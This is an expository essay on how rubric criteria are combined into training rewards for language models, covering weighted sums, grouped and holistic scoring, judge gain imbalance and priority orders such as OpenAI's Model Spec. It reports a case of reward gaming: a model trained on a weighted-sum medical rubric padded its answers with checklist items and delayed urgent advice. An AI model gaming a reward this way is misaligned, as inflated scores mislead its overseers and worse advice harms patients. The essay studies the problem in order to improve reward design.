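Rubrics usually contain criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compare two ways of combining them. *Explicit aggregation* checks each criterion separately and computes

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. *Implicit aggregation* shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one rating from 1 to 10.

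Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the resulting rewards. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, scoring up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's ratings without a rubric. That figure reflects the benefit of having a rubric, not the difference between the two ways of combining its criteria. They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to practitioners.

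A weighted sum can also contradict its own rubric. The weights were 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid. But in the sum, meeting one additional important criterion and one additional optional one makes up for the omission exactly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a model can exploit this. The experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured its *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and its *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used.

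| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria with one holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model wrote four times as much after training, and in one case it did not advise calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters in. Edits to the untrained model's answers showed why: naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

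All-or-nothing groups change this incentive. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time, independently. If the reward sums the criteria, a small improvement on any of them adds the same amount. If the group counts only when all three are met, improving on the hard criterion adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per unit of probability, while improving on an easy one adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

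This is good evidence against the plain weighted sum for medical advice, since two of the alternatives kept the criteria word for word. It is weaker evidence for any particular replacement, because the holistic score did as well as ProRubric, and every model in the table that was trained on a rubric reward remained far below the untrained one on appropriateness. Training the model to imitate the data set's sample answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The judge also read the grouped criteria together and returned one verdict, so the experiment changed the judge's task along with the rule. The problem did not arise on writing prompts, where training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

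### Equal weights without equal influence

Adding up scores across criteria may give some criteria more influence than the developer intended, because judges can be more decisive about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score a criterion by the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The paper defines a criterion's *gain* as its average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for responses that don't. A criterion's influence on the total is its weight times its gain.

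For example, suppose three criteria have equal weights, but meeting them raises a response's score by 30, 10 and 10 points respectively. A response that meets only the first criterion beats one that meets only the other two, by 30 points to 20. The same problem affects X, Y and Z. If the judge's scores on the third principle were half as large, the totals would be 19, 15 and 16, and X would win instead of Z.

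Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the rankings worse. On one data set, the share of response groups that a judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale. One reason is that a small gain often comes with a lot of noise, and dividing by the gain magnifies that noise. Turning each score into a yes or no lowered the share to 31.4% because it produced many ties. Fan and colleagues' method limits how far any single criterion can separate two responses, and it ranked responses more accurately than the other methods they compared.

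Another option, RLVR², keeps only the order of the responses on each criterion and fits Bradley-Terry strengths, so the judge's scale no longer matters. Like other rank-based methods, it ignores the size of leads, so it would treat Z's four-point lead over Y on the third principle like a one-point lead.

Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking as the one based on the number of criteria met. Their results therefore show how to compute an equal-weight count from noisy scores. They can't show whether a count is the right rule, and the medical experiment suggests that it often isn't.

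### Priority orders

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, relies mainly on priorities. OpenAI (2025) explains in the October 2025 edition that its overall goals are too broad to dictate what to do when they conflict. The document therefore gives each rule and instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the levels work:

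- Users and developers can't override hard rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm.
- Explicit instructions can override defaults such as objectivity.
- Context alone can change defaults about tone and style.

A hard rule against helping to make bombs overrides a user's request for that help, but a user's request to be roasted normally overrides the default against abuse. The order ranks sources of instruction as well as values, and a user can change which principles apply. Where no level settles the matter, the model has to use judgment, as when an agent must weigh avoiding irreversible actions against finishing a task quickly.

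Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final changes. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many revisions, and mentions a programme called collective alignment. Public comments can therefore influence the order, but the company decides it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to the document on 18 August 2026.

In Arrow's terms, a strict priority order is a dictatorship, because the result follows the top principle whenever that principle distinguishes two responses. It satisfies Arrow's other conditions, including unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is sensible to give top priority to a rule against helping to build weapons, though few people would accept giving it to one voter.

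A strict order of principles works best when the top ones are pass-or-fail, because most responses pass and the lower principles then decide between them. With finely graded scores, ties are rare, so the lower principles rarely affect the result. In the example, X wins when the first principle has strict priority, despite scoring only 2 on the third. If responses must instead score at least 5 on the third principle, X is eliminated, and Z wins because it scores highest of the rest on the first.

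### Which grounds still apply to principles

Several of the usual reasons for choosing a rule assume that the evaluators are people or tasks with equal standing. When the evaluators are principles, the most doubtful of these is anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two evaluators swap verdicts. Swapping the verdicts under "don't help with weapons" and "be concise" should often change which response wins.

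Unanimity still makes sense, since it is hard to defend preferring a response that does worse on every principle. But its value depends on which principles are listed. The medical rubrics did not penalise burying urgent advice under unrequested material, so a long answer could do better on the listed criteria and still be worse for the patient.

When searching for a true ranking, a developer can reasonably treat disagreement among repeated judgments on one principle as error, but has no reason to treat disagreement between principles such as honesty and kindness that way, because they aren't noisy reports of the same fact. Welfare belongs to the people the responses affect, not to the principles, so a developer could show those people the responses each rule selects, without revealing the rule, and ask which they prefer.

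Aggregation by Consistency works poorly if the developer splits the list of principles, because authors often write principles to balance one another. Suppose two principles reward detail and two reward brevity. One of the three ways to divide the four into equal halves puts both detail principles together, so the halves favour opposite kinds of answer even though the full list is balanced. With only three principles, one half always has at most one.

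It makes more sense to keep the list intact and compare different judges who apply it, such as judges from different model families. For the first step, the developer can split the participants into two halves, have each half select statements under each candidate rule, such as overall agreement or group-aware consensus, and compare the two selections.

Huang and colleagues released their anonymised votes, so anyone could try this. The agreement may not be high. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139, and a consensus score near the cutoff has a standard error of about 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70 and the cutoff was 0.723, so chance probably decided whether many statements near the middle entered the constitution.
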